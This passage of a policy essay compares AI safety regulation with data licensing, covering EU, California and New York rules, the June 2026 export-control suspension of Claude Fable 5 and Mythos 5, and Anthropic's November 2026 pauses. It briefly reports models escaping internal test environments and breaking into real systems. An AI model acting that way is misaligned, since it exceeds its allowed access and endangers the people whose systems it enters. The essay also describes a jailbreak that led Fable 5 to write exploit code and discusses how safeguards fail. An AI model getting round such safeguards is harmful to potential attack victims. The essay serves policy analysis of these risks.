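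The code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. Developers define the risk levels themselves, so two companies could make different decisions from the same test results.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't require developers to get anyone's approval. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report on each new frontier model at release and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework.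 This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a developer can weaken them by publishing a new framework and its reasons for the change.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have made release conditional by banning the deployment of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and left duties, backed by fines, to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

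Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state transparency laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, and it proposes a federal framework. Anthropic opposes letting Congress override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as that framework. It would leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its current term ends in January 2027. The new House will have a Democratic majority, and Johnson notes that its leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority. Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so that states could go further in most areas.

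The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei credits it with encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord doesn't make any training run or release unlawful.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The US government has nevertheless used an export law to force a company to withdraw a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

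Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what happened next:

1. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.
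2. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
3. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
4. On 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and even to Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't give details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

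The safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour in the report, and they didn't. Whether that counts as a failure depends on their purpose, because Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would stay within a margin of safety. The company tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

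Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in treating the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which had led the government to act.

Access returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier and made several commitments. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and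 report malicious activity. Anthropic separately committed to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.

The order worked like a continuing condition with unwritten terms. Anthropic could not have known in advance that one narrow jailbreak would end its permission to serve the model, or what repair would restore that permission. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

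In the government's defense, waiting for complete evidence about a cyberattack tool could be a serious mistake, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Those would be better reasons for a quick, temporary order than for an unexplained one. The order also didn't affect the legality of the training. Anthropic kept the weights and could repair the service around them.

### The pause of November 2026

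Five months later, Anthropic held models back without an order. Amodei revealed several decisions on 30 November, and press reports partly ran them together.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He gave no end date for the pause. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

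Separately, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as applying the delay to pretraining, from November to January, although Johnson describes it as a delay to a release. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow.

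The release pause makes release conditional on an output filter. The postponement applies earlier, before training, when there is no model whose outputs can be tested, so the evidence has to come from the company's security and its experience with earlier models. Anthropic has not published a threshold for either, and it alone decides when they are sufficient.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could verify the postponement. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model, in which case the pause would be part of its normal cycle. Another replied that a false public statement would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions. Anthropic has given outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have.

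There is better evidence that the company put resources into safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

The delay's effect on safety is harder to estimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Amodei is describing the company's competitive position, and research that continues during the pause can make up most of the lost time. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it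 uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company continues this practice, Lifland expects it to matter more than the six-week delay, postponing the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so. This counts in its favour, but outsiders could not have required the pause and can't require it to continue.

### Safety rules and data rules compared

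| Rule | What it gates | When | Evidence | Who must prove it | Tolerable failure rate | Can permission end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper's licence with a continuing condition | Training on the archive and use of the model | Throughout use | Outputs, logs and tests | The newspaper, unless the licence requires the developer to report | Whatever the parties agree | Yes |
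| Fair use | Copying for training | In a later lawsuit | Purpose, market effect and outputs | The developer | No set number | A court can find that the copying was never lawful |
| EU safety chapter | Development, release and use | Before each stage and afterwards | Risk assessments and capability tests | The developer | The developer sets its own risk levels | Yes, the Commission can seek withdrawal under the AI Act |
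| California's SB 53 | Nothing | At release, with later reports | The developer's framework and reports | The state, if it sues | None set | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Training, internal use and release | Before and after each stage | Company assessments and outside tests | The developer at first; unclear in a dispute | "Unacceptable risk", with no number | Yes |
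| June 2026 export controls | Access by foreign nationals | Three days after release | A reported jailbreak | Anthropic, in practice | None stated | Yes, at once |
| November 2026 pauses | Pretraining and general release | Before each | Anthropic's own tests and judgment | Anthropic, to itself | None published | Anthropic can extend or end them |
| Draft international agreement | Large training runs | Before and during training | Records and inspection of chips | Developers and governments | None, because it doesn't depend on outputs | Yes, for a run that breaks the limits |

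The safety rules cover more stages than the data rules do, but none of them has a published failure rate. A newspaper can count the words a model copies, but a safety regulator would have to say how many jailbreaks are too many, and one that works on everything may matter more than a hundred minor ones.

### Payment and catastrophe

If a chatbot copies a paragraph from a newspaper once in a million answers, the developer can pay for the copies and both can keep operating. If each copy costs the newspaper $5,000, a budget of $1 million a year covers 200 copies. For an attack that does $100 billion of damage, the same budget covers the expected loss only if the probability of the attack is at most one in 100,000 a year.

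Nobody could confirm so small a risk by watching the model in use, because it would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident. A developer instead has to estimate the chance that an attacker completes each necessary step. Suppose ten serious attackers try each year, the safeguards stop all but 1 percent of them, monitoring misses a tenth of those who get through, and 1 percent of the ones it misses have the skill and materials to finish. The chance of a catastrophe is then about one in 10,000 a year, still ten times too high. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and all ten get past the safeguards, the chance rises to about one in 100. These numbers are invented, but any safety case that multiplies several small probabilities can fail in this way if one safeguard stops working against every attacker at once.

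An attacker can also keep trying. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 500 tries would almost certainly succeed. This isn't a forecast for Fable 5, because Anthropic says the rare answers its new classifier misses may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring could catch someone who tried that often.

Damages can't compensate for harm here as they can in copyright, because they may exceed what a developer owns and money doesn't restore lives. Amodei still wants liability to apply alongside regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with a safety law. Under this standard, the victims would bear the loss if a careful developer's model contributed to an attack.

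The contrast with data isn't complete, however. Most safety failures are small, and according to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak was one of them. Money can't repair some data failures either. If a chatbot tells a burglar where the witness from the 2009 trial lives, damages may come too late.

### Harm inside the company

A copied article does the newspaper little practical harm until someone outside the developer's company reads it. Even if the model's weights themselves infringe copyright, as the Munich court held, the newspaper loses few readers before the chatbot goes on sale.

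A capable model can do harm before any customer uses it. Johnson recalls that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments, and that some broke into real systems while pursuing their assigned goals. A condition that applied only at release would not have prevented this. A thief could also copy the weights before release and run them without the developer's filters, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

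Safety conditions therefore have to apply at several points. A developer could show that its security is good enough before it starts pretraining, test the finished model in isolation before employees use it widely, and test the filters before customers get access. Amodei's proposal similarly requires a new risk assessment whenever a company begins training or internally deploying a frontier model. The first assessment will be the weakest, just as the newspaper's developer couldn't prove much with a small trial model. The last will have the best evidence, but by then the company will have paid for training and will face pressure to release the model.

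### What each field could borrow

Data licences could borrow the idea of an embedded evaluator from AI safety policy. An evaluator already working inside the company could search its logs for the newspaper's articles, so the newspaper would avoid the long wait that the publishers suing OpenAI faced. The licence would have to make the evaluator answerable to both the newspaper and the developer, because an evaluator whom the developer can dismiss at will has a reason to be lenient.

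Licences could also rank breaches by severity. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon and Google, are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If a newspaper adapted these criteria, a prompt that recovers one article already free on the web would rank low, and the licence could require payment. A simple prompt that works on the whole subscriber archive would rank high, and the licence could require suspension.

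Regulators, in turn, could learn from well-drafted licences. A licence can specify which prompts count, what failure rate ends permission, how long repairs may take and who must prove each point. It can also limit false alarms, which safety rules mostly neglect. The June repair made Fable 5 refuse more ordinary coding requests, and a regulator that counts only jailbreaks will push other developers towards the same result.

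The thirty-day repair period doesn't transfer well to AI safety policy. Thirty days is reasonable for fixing a chatbot that copies news articles, but waiting that long could be disastrous when a jailbreak helps people attack a power grid. A safety statute could let an agency suspend a model immediately for a serious danger, then require the agency to explain why within a few days and name the test the model must pass to restore access.
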